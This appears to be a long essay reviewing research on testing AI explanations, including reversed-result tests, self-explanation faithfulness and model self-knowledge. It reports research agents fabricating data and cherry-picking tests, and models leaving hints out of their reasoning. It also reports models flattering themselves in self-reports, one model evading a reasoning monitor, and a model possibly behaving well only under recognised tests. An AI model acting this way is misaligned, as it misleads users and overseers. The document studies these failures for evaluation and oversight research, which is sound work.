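Knowing an outcome also makes it seem more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that the war had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each ending would have seemed without that knowledge. People tended to rate whichever ending he had told them as more likely, whether or not it was true. *Hindsight bias* quotes his later conclusion that when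 people underestimate how surprising the past was, they test their beliefs too weakly and so find little reason to change them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, draws a stricter lesson in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." Someone in a chatroom had told him that paramedics dismissed a friend's chest pains and left. Although this conflicted with what Yudkowsky knew about ambulance crews, he explained it by supposing that they must have been sure it was nothing. The friend turned out to have made the story up.

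In other words, the likelihood ratio is 1. But a knowledgeable person can also explain either outcome. A doctor can explain why a drug lowered blood pressure and, if told that the drug raised it instead, think of a mechanism for that too. The doctor's knowledge shows if the second explanation is more forced or comes with a warning that the result is surprising.

### A test with reversed and missing results

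A tester could measure that difference in a generative system as follows:

1. Choose established findings that the system and the judges are unlikely to know, including plenty that go against common sense.
2. Prepare four versions of each: the real result, its reverse, shuffled data in which no pattern remains, and no data at all.
3. Give each version to the system in a new conversation, with the same request for an explanation and permission to reply that the result looks doubtful or that there is nothing to explain.
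4. Ask judges who don't know the real results to rate how convincing each explanation is.
5. Ask other judges to rate the bare results without any explanation.

Judges may prefer a real result just because it sounds more likely, so the last step is needed to credit the explanation only for what it adds.

Suppose the explanations convince judges for 80% of the real results and 72% of the reversed ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a convinced reader who started at 50% should move to only 53%. The scores for shuffled and missing data help to show what is wrong when the ratio is low:

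| Real result | Reversed result | Shuffled or no data | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Weak, or the system doubts it | System finds nothing to explain | Explanations depend on the facts |
| Convincing | Convincing | System finds nothing to explain | System justifies any result it receives |
| Convincing | Convincing | Convincing | Explanations don't depend on the facts |
| Weak | Convincing | Same account as for the reversed result | System repeats a popular misconception |

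Explaining a reversed result is a harsh test. Someone who asks why a drug raised blood pressure implies that it did, and a system that accepts this premise is being ordinarily cooperative. A convincing explanation of a reversed result shows that such explanations are weak evidence for the results they explain, but it doesn't prove that the system was careless. Shuffled data test the system more fairly, because it can examine the data and nobody has told it that a result is true.

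### Arguing for wrong answers

Existing experiments cover parts of this procedure. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told three models, all now old, to argue for the second-best answers to 500 common-sense questions. For the question of what a government sometimes has too much of, ChatGPT argued for "trouble" rather than the expected answer, "control". People's ratings of how convincing the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.96 to 3.53 after they read GPT-4's explanations. The ratings rose by only 0.06 after Claude's explanations and 0.10 after ChatGPT's.

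This is modest evidence. The average rating before anyone read an explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 for the same answers, a bigger difference than any of the explanations made. Also, "trouble" isn't really a false answer. The researchers didn't collect ratings for explanations of the right answers, so we can't tell from their figures whether the right answers had an advantage.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, included both right and wrong answers. Their 180 questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. GPT-5.4 mini supplied the answers (84 right and 96 wrong) and the explanations. Fourteen AI models then judged each answer with the picture in front of them. These are their average rates, with likelihood ratios calculated from them:

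| Judges saw the answer and | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 76.7% | 57.6% | 1.33 |
| A plain explanation | 87.4% | 70.3% | 1.24 |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% | 1.24 |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 1.25 |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, so acceptance became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right, while rejection became stronger evidence that it was wrong. Judges rejected wrong answers 1.8 times as often as right ones without an explanation, and 2.4 times as often with a plain explanation. This fits the study's finding of no clear change in the judges' overall ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, persuasion techniques such as threats and flattery added nothing to a plain explanation.

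The study also included a vacuous explanation, which mentioned "key visual elements" and "spatial arrangement" without naming anything in the picture. It made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer. Of the wrong answers that judges had called definitely incorrect, they accepted 10% with the vacuous explanation and 36% to 39% with a plausible one. When the explanation came from a different question, they rejected 30.7 percentage points more of the right answers. So an explanation had to support the answer to persuade the judges, but could be persuasive without fitting the picture.

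Cai and colleagues also compared persuasive arguments written with and without access to the picture. The judges rejected 29.6% of wrong answers when the writer had seen the picture and 30.1% when the writer had not. These similar rates are only weak evidence that seeing the picture makes no difference to how persuasive an explanation is. The writer without the picture was rewriting reasoning that the model had produced while looking at it, so information from the picture could still reach the argument. A proper blind condition would give the writer only the question and the answer.

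The judges did use the pictures. When the researchers replaced them with blank images for 11 of the models, the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation, although explanations misled Luna on a second set of images. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the share of deliberately wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

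In the reversed-result test, we therefore learn little from an AI judge's high score alone. The useful measure is how much lower the same judge scores explanations of reversed results than explanations of the actual results.

### Finding patterns in shuffled data

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the null-data part of the procedure. The researchers gave GPT-5.2-Codex, an AI agent that writes and runs its own analysis code, eleven real datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) and explained its conclusion. It also analysed copies of the datasets in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

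The agent analysed the real and shuffled versions of each dataset 100 times. Between runs, the researchers made changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns, renaming columns, or opening with a remark that the answer was surely yes. They then applied two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 0.2:

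overlap = ∫ min(density of answers on real data, density of answers on shuffled data)

The overlap is easy to work out by hand for yes-or-no answers. Suppose an agent answers yes in 90% of runs on real data and 5% of runs on shuffled data. The two sets of runs share 5 percentage points of yes answers and 10 of no answers, so the overlap is 0.15. If the agent instead answers yes in 60% of the shuffled runs, the overlap rises to 0.7, and the likelihood ratio of a yes falls from 18 to 1.5.

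Five of the eleven datasets passed both checks. Two cases show why the shuffled copies were necessary. On average, the agent answered yes slightly more strongly for a dataset on class sizes in schools (55.8) than for one on mortgage lending (53.5). But the overlap with shuffled data was also higher for schools (0.28, compared with 0.10 for mortgages), so the agent's yes about schools was harder to distinguish from its response to noise.

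The other five datasets failed both checks. The agent's average answer on the real data was no, which may be correct, so the failures don't show that it invented a pattern. In simulations based on two of these datasets, the agent's no became firmer as the researchers strengthened the pattern, because the pattern ran opposite to the one in the question. A scale from no to yes can't easily distinguish a reversed pattern from no pattern, so a tester should ask about each separately.

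A single run is poor evidence that a relationship exists. For each of the eleven datasets, the agent answered yes in at least one run, and it sometimes reported a strong relationship in shuffled data. In some of these cases it misunderstood statistical significance. In others it tried several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value. A reader of the finished report would see a plausible test with a significant result. An AI supervisor's estimates of how stable a conclusion was didn't help much, because they correlated only weakly with how often the agent gave a higher answer in other runs (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

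Human analysts disagree too. In an earlier project, human analysts wrote 29 reports on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Data scientists scored those reports on the same scale, and 76% counted as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses. Some of the variation therefore comes from the questions, and a tester would ideally give the shuffled data to people as well.

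Research agents also encounter missing data that nobody removed on purpose. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining earlier studies of weight gain. A tool reported that it couldn't read the numbers in one source because they were in images, and that it couldn't make them up. The agent assumed some baseline weights, filled in the averages and reported a significant effect (p = 0.047). The p-value was meaningless because part of the data was invented, but it made the conclusion look well supported.

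How often this happens is uncertain. The same paper describes such inventions as rare, while *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, on which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. The tasks and definitions differ too much for an average to be meaningful. *Beyond fabrication* also cites evidence that research agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict, the failure that a reversed result is meant to expose.

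### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

The facts about a neural network include what it has learned, which researchers can erase by replacing its learned weights with random numbers. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly determined a network's classification. Some methods then produced very different maps, but others produced nearly the same maps as before, which still outlined the object much as a simple edge detector would. Such a map looks like a good explanation because people expect the object to matter, but it reveals little about what the network learned.

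In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that each respond to only a little of the text. A second language model read examples of text that activated a feature and described what they had in common. The researchers scored each description by how well a model could use it to recognize which words activated the feature.

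In the largest model the researchers tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions scored about as well when the weights were random as when the model was fully trained. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the method had found what the model learned, even when the model had learned nothing. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for smaller models. As a control, the researchers gave every word a new random code each time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance.

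Unlike the invented weights, these descriptions may well have been accurate. A random network still responds differently to different words, and its features tended to respond to one word or a few, so a description such as "active on the word *river*" can be true of it. A high score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned something. The trained model's features became less tied to single words in its later layers, while the random models' features didn't. Tests of such descriptions should therefore include a random network for comparison and some measure of how abstract the features are.

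A related method tests a model's explanation of its own answers by changing the input, but it also raises the problem of whether the explanation describes the model at all.

### Evidence that models can tell the difference

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which models chose between results instead of explaining them. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a benchmark built from recent neuroscience abstracts. Each question paired a real abstract with an altered version whose result was substantially different but still coherent. The researchers counted the version to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice.

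The models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time, and 171 human experts did so 63.4% of the time. Experts who rated their knowledge of the topic highest reached only 66.2%. If the models found false abstracts as convincing as real ones, they would have scored 50%. When both versions are equally likely to be real, the odds that the models' choice is correct are about 4.4 to 1, compared with about 1.7 to 1 for the experts.

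The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, and they also did worse when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same field. This suggests they weren't simply judging whether a sentence sounded right. Their answers didn't just match the experts' expectations either, because how hard a question was for models correlated only weakly with how hard it was for people (0.15), although it correlated strongly between different models (0.75).

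Models trained for conversation did worse than their base versions. Luo and colleagues suspect that this training interferes with scientific inference. That would fit the worry about approval training, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the gap.

It is less clear what the models relied on. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so the skill may rest on general pattern learning that has little in common with how a scientist reads. This matters less for whether the models are in contact with the facts, since even a strange pattern is useful if it separates true results from false ones. The greater limitation is that the models never had to explain anything. A model can assign a low probability to a reversed result and still write a convincing explanation when a user presents it as true.

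*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark that changes the evidence step by step. It contains 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain line of cancer cells. A model states how probable a hypothesis is, then sees up to 16 results from related experiments. To study how beliefs changed, the researchers had models give a new probability after each result.

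On average, every model's belief rose after supporting results, fell after opposing ones and moved little after inconclusive ones, as expected of a system that responds to evidence. But the models overreacted. Igoe and colleagues measure this with a slope β, which is 1 when the changes in belief are the right size and below 1 when they are too large. If β were 0.5, a result that led a model to quadruple its odds should only have doubled them.

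The probabilities were also poor. The researchers scored them with the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses were supported, so the best constant answer is 50%, which scores 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not do significantly better than that. Yet for a randomly chosen pair of one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, these models gave the supported one the higher probability about three times in four. Their probabilities helped distinguish supported hypotheses from unsupported ones but were generally too low.

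Training on real outcomes helped. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to predict whether hypotheses were supported, and it reached a Brier score of 0.177. But some of the gain was specific to the subject. When they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it still gave probabilities on a sensible scale but lost much of its ability to pick out the true hypotheses.

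These findings suggest an easy addition to the reversed-result test. Before asking for an explanation, the tester can describe the experiment in a separate conversation and ask how likely each result is. If the system rates the real result as more likely but then explains the reversed one without expressing doubt, the explanation left out relevant information the system had.

### When the system already knows the result

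A system's training data may include the real finding. The system could then express doubt about the reversed version because of that training, without using the data it was given. It would pass the test on published findings but might fail on new ones.

Luo and colleagues checked for memorization by measuring how predictable each abstract was to a model and how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but very predictable to the model has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, where the researchers knew a model's training data, texts in that data often scored about the same as texts outside it. The check can therefore detect a memorized text but can easily miss an article that appeared only once in the training data. Models also did no better on papers from early 2023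 than on later ones, which is some reassurance that earlier drafts hadn't leaked into the training data.

Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may have encountered its datasets before. One dataset concerns a 2014 claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, which other researchers disputed in print the same year. The agent's average answer was no, but it may have reached that answer either from the data or from having already read the published criticism.

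Replacing the column names with labels such as "feature1", as was done in some runs, makes a dataset harder to recognize, but it also removes information that a good analyst would use. Someone who doesn't know that a column records wind speed can't judge whether it should be linked to deaths. Testing on unpublished results avoids this trade-off, because the system can't have read the answer even if the names are left in place.

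## When a model explains itself, is the account about that model?

A self-explanation is a model's account of why it gave an answer or how it would behave. Testers can check one by running the model again to produce new results, so they don't need to find unpublished ones. If a model writes that it recommended a hotel because of the low price, a tester can double the price, ask 30 more times and count how often the model still recommends that hotel. A gardener can't test an explanation about a tomato plant this way, because the same plant can't be grown again in drier soil.

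### Faithful and plausible explanations

A self-explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the model's behaviour, and plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader. It can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model's explanation might cite a hotel's low price, which is a sensible reason to recommend it, when the model picked that hotel because it came first in the list.

Researchers usually don't know the true causes of a model's behaviour, so they often test something easier to measure, such as counterfactual simulatability. This is how well an explanation lets someone predict what a system does when the input changes. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. A model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer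 that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has given the reader a wrong idea of the model, even if the answer about starfish is correct.

A reader can often guess what a model will do without any explanation, so a tester has to measure what the explanation adds. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, showed GPT-5 mini a passage and a small model's answer to one question about it, and had it predict the small model's answer to another question. They then added an explanation of the first answer and calculated

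gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Explanations that the small models wrote after answering improved predictions of those models by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the improvement was about 2 points. Fluency makes people more willing to accept an explanation, but here it did little to help predict the model.

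### Finding the cause of a mistake

Most earlier tests of self-explanations planted a known cause in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to an exam question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. Their study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and they named the procedure CHIVE. It has four steps:

1. Run a model 30 times on each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
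2. Have another model look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and write a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. Have an AI agent investigate the cause with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, it collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

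In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B described code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.

The agent attributed the mistake to the names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma made the mistake 93% of the time when given the function alone, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. Adding a comment that stated what the two inputs really did reduced the rate only to 73%.

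Karvonen and colleagues often find the agent's written explanations compelling, but they expect many to be partly wrong or to leave out important causes. They therefore don't use the explanations as correct answers, and test predictors only on what happened when the agent edited the prompts.

Each test question describes one edit and asks whether it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer is yes if the rate moved by 50 points or more, and no if it moved by 15 or less. The researchers leave out edits with effects in between. The edits that had no effect are hard to spot because they had seemed promising enough for the agent to try.

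The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Its AUROC score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

### Does it help to look inside the model?

Some of the predictors could also use a tool that reads activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words. The third tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into features with short descriptions. These are the scores for predicting Gemma's behaviour:

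| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat simply reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a quirk and an investigator had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted quirk stands out in the activations because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. In natural behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, and the predictor needs to know whether it matters.

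The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely linked them as cause and effect. The natural-language autoencoder did so explicitly for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered.

Sometimes the autoencoder's descriptions supported a plausible but wrong explanation. When a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. The descriptions were full of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. In fact, Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor without the autoencoder had noticed the name there and got the question right.

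There are good reasons not to dismiss these tools on this evidence. The test stands in for harder cases where rerunning the model is impossible, since anyone who can rerun it with an edited prompt doesn't need a tool to predict the result. In their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer signs in the activations.

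They also point out that Anthropic often uses the tools to study what a model believed, for example that it was allowed to bypass a restriction. But such a finding is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the restriction without that belief, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment supports them.

Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, commented on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the summary. He thought the tools might have helped here and counted their failure against them. But he has more hope for them in cases that are hard to test from outside, such as a model that behaves well only because it has recognized a safety test. A tester would need to compare the model's behavior in the test with its behavior in a realistic situation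 where it could do serious harm, and such situations are very hard to fake.

### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can teach a model about its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change what they had done. They then tested the models on hints, which the training hadn't targeted. Some hints gave a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and others were cues in exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer.

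In every case the model had given the answer that the hint suggested. It then had to say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The likelihood ratio shows how much a "yes" is worth:

| Who answered, and type of hint | "Yes" when the hint had mattered | "Yes" when it had not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training, opinion | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, opinion | 82% | 9% | 9.1 |
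| Claude Opus 4.8, opinion | 67% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, exam cue | 99% | 99% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, exam cue | 83% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, exam cue | 75% | 10% | 7.5 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B's answers were uninformative because it nearly always said yes. After training, they were good evidence about the influence of opinions and weak evidence about exam cues. The larger model, by contrast, hardly ever said yes. After training, it recognized 45% of the exam cues that had mattered, up from 19%, but only 11% of the opinions that had mattered, up from none.

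On new CHIVE questions, both trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading their transcripts. That is a large improvement for a small model like Qwen3-8B, but a capable outsider could have provided much the same information. Other researchers have already adopted the method. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes running CHIVE on Qwen3.6-27B to produce training data.

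The results were worse when the models had to explain their answers in their own words. Before training, they almost never attributed an answer to the user's opinion. After training, Qwen3-8B did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected the answer and 82% of the cases where it hadn't. When asked to explain Qwen3-8B's answers, Claude Opus 4.8 attributed every one to the user's opinion.

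When an answer agrees with a user, it is easy to explain it by saying that the model was following the user. Opus gave this explanation for every answer, so it didn't help identify which answers the user had changed. Only the larger Qwen model improved with training. Its accuracy at attributing answers to hints, across both types, rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the models' explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident claims about specific edits were often wrong.

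### Strangers to themselves

People also ask models about their general tendencies, such as whether they would give in to pressure or misuse a tool. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such self-descriptions with measured behaviour, using nine sets of tests and 12 model configurations from six AI developers. To test sycophancy, for example, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each of many exam subjects, and had the model predict these rates.

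They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relation. These are the averages over all tests and models:

| What the models were told | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
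| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

When a model was given only a description, its account of itself was almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. Giving a model the exact items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is well within the margin of error.

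The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because it comes from averaging several models' answers. Averaging cancels some of their individual errors and would improve the prediction even if each model had a little self-knowledge. A fairer comparison uses a single model's answers, which correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

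This is a kind of fact-change test that changes which model the description is supposed to be about. The description fits other models nearly as well, so it must consist mostly of things that are true of AI assistants in general, or widely believed about them.

That would be unavoidable if all models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself:

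model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the measurable variation is specific to that model. The estimates ranged from about 4% on a test of which exam subjects are hard for models to about 97% on tests of whether AI agents follow policies. Models therefore differ a great deal in some areas, but their self-descriptions left out most of those differences. However, the policy tests involve long interactions, and a model that sees only the opening may be unable to predict the rest even if it can describe its own tendencies accurately.

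When the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, a model's predictions from the exact items still added a little, with a correlation of +0.12 (95% confidence interval, 0.05 to 0.20). This might be self-knowledge, but it might also come from reading the items carefully.

Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. A model asked about itself would then repeat the common description of AI assistants in the first person, whether or not that description fits it.

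Asking models about themselves does change their answers in one way, by making them more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, they were 9 points lower. On the capability test, where a high rate is flattering, their estimates for themselves were higher. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had correctly predicted in advance that models would understate their harmful behaviour.

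Someone who has to rely on a model's word should therefore ask it what AI agents in general would do. That answer predicts the model's behaviour at least as well as its answer about itself, and is less flattering. Measuring how other models behave is better still and requires no self-report. Their average behaviour correlated at +0.53 with the behaviour of the model in question.

The most advanced models in the study showed no significant improvement in describing themselves, although the results don't rule out a small one. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the model partly learned to describe how it behaved before the training.

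### Is written reasoning more faithful?

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can influence the answer, so there is some reason to expect it to be more faithful. In Hong and Roth's experiment, step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of a model's other answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations written afterwards.

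But much of this gain wasn't specific to the model. Llama 3 8B's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, such as the fact that it didn't contain an answer, and the rest may be specific to Llama.

Reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar omission when it worked out a cosine backward from the user's answer but presented it as an ordinary step.

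Those hints were artificial, but Karvonen and colleagues found similar omissions in ordinary requests. A user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show listed, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although its popularity had not changed.

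In another case, a user wanted an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning contained nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30 responses, so information about the real Wilson had evidently overridden the request. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

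Some kinds of training could make reasoning less faithful. If developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. As with approval training, anyone who monitored only the reasoning would see an improvement, even though the model still took the shortcuts.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's safety report on the model of that name. Google writes that it avoids training directly against the monitors that read the model's reasoning, or using their output as a training signal, to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring.

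That policy removes one pressure on the reasoning but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete. According to thezvi's review of the report, Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often evade a monitor that reads it when given a motive. Evading the monitor makes the model perform worse on hard tasks, which suggests that monitoring works best where a model needs its written reasoning to succeed.

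### Evidence that models have some access to themselves

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer doesn't have. To test for this, researchers usually train the model and a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it is probably using information that isn't in the record.

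Karvonen and colleagues ran this test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. But Felix Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could learn to predict properties of their own responses better than other models could, although not whether a hint had influenced them. Belinda Li and colleagues did find an advantage in predicting the influence of hints, using the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues.

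Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile. It may also take more training data to appear when the questions are varied, because a model has to learn how it generally behaves before private information can improve its predictions.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Nothing in the conversation revealed the concept, so the model couldn't have worked out the right answer from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. The ability was unreliable but stronger in more capable models.

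This doesn't necessarily conflict with *Strangers to Themselves*. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model could learn to report a property of a single response because that property is present in the computation that produces the response. No single computation contains how often the model gives in to pressure across thousands of conversations. If they are right, a model might sometimes report accurately on what it is processing now and still have no special knowledge of whether it would lie under pressure later.

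## Does the explanation predict things its readers did not expect?

A gardener who suspects a lack of nitrogen asks an AI system why a tomato plant is yellowing, and the system says it was overwatered. Either cause would explain the yellow leaves, but overwatering would probably also have rotted the roots, which the gardener doesn't expect. If the roots turn out to be brown and soft, that is some evidence for the explanation, because a system that merely repeated the gardener's suspicion would not have predicted root rot.

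A correct prediction supports an explanation more strongly when it would have been unlikely to come true if the explanation were false. Suppose a gardener thinks there is a 20% chance that overwatering turned a plant's leaves yellow, and that 90% of overwatered plants have rotten roots but only 10% of other yellowing plants do. Finding rot multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the gardener's belief to 69%. The explanation also predicts that the leaves will still be yellow tomorrow. If that happens with 90% of overwatered plants and 85% of the others, seeing it would raise a 20% belief only to 21%.

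### Does it matter which came first?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that a confirmation of a theory should count only if, without the theory, we would have expected something incompatible with it. His main example was Einstein's prediction of how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, which could easily have failed when astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919. He contrasted this with the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper found that each theory could explain with equal ease why one man would push a child into the water to drown it and why another would give his life trying to save the child.

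Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole research programmes. He called a programme progressive if it keeps making novel predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit what is already known. One of his examples was Newton's theory, which Edmond Halley used to predict the return of a comet. The comet came back in 1758, after Halley had died.

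This standard is too strict if "novel" means unknown at the time. When Einstein explained in 1915 why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years, yet physicists still count the explanation as strong support for general relativity. Elie Zahar therefore proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if the theorist didn't use it to construct the theory. It is hard to know which facts are novel for a language model by that definition, because its training text may contain almost any published fact.

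In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes held that it makes no difference in itself whether someone proposes a hypothesis before or after examining the evidence. Bayes' rule seems to support him, because it has no term for timing. Rotten roots favour overwatering by a factor of 9 whether the gardener dug them up last week or digs them up tomorrow.

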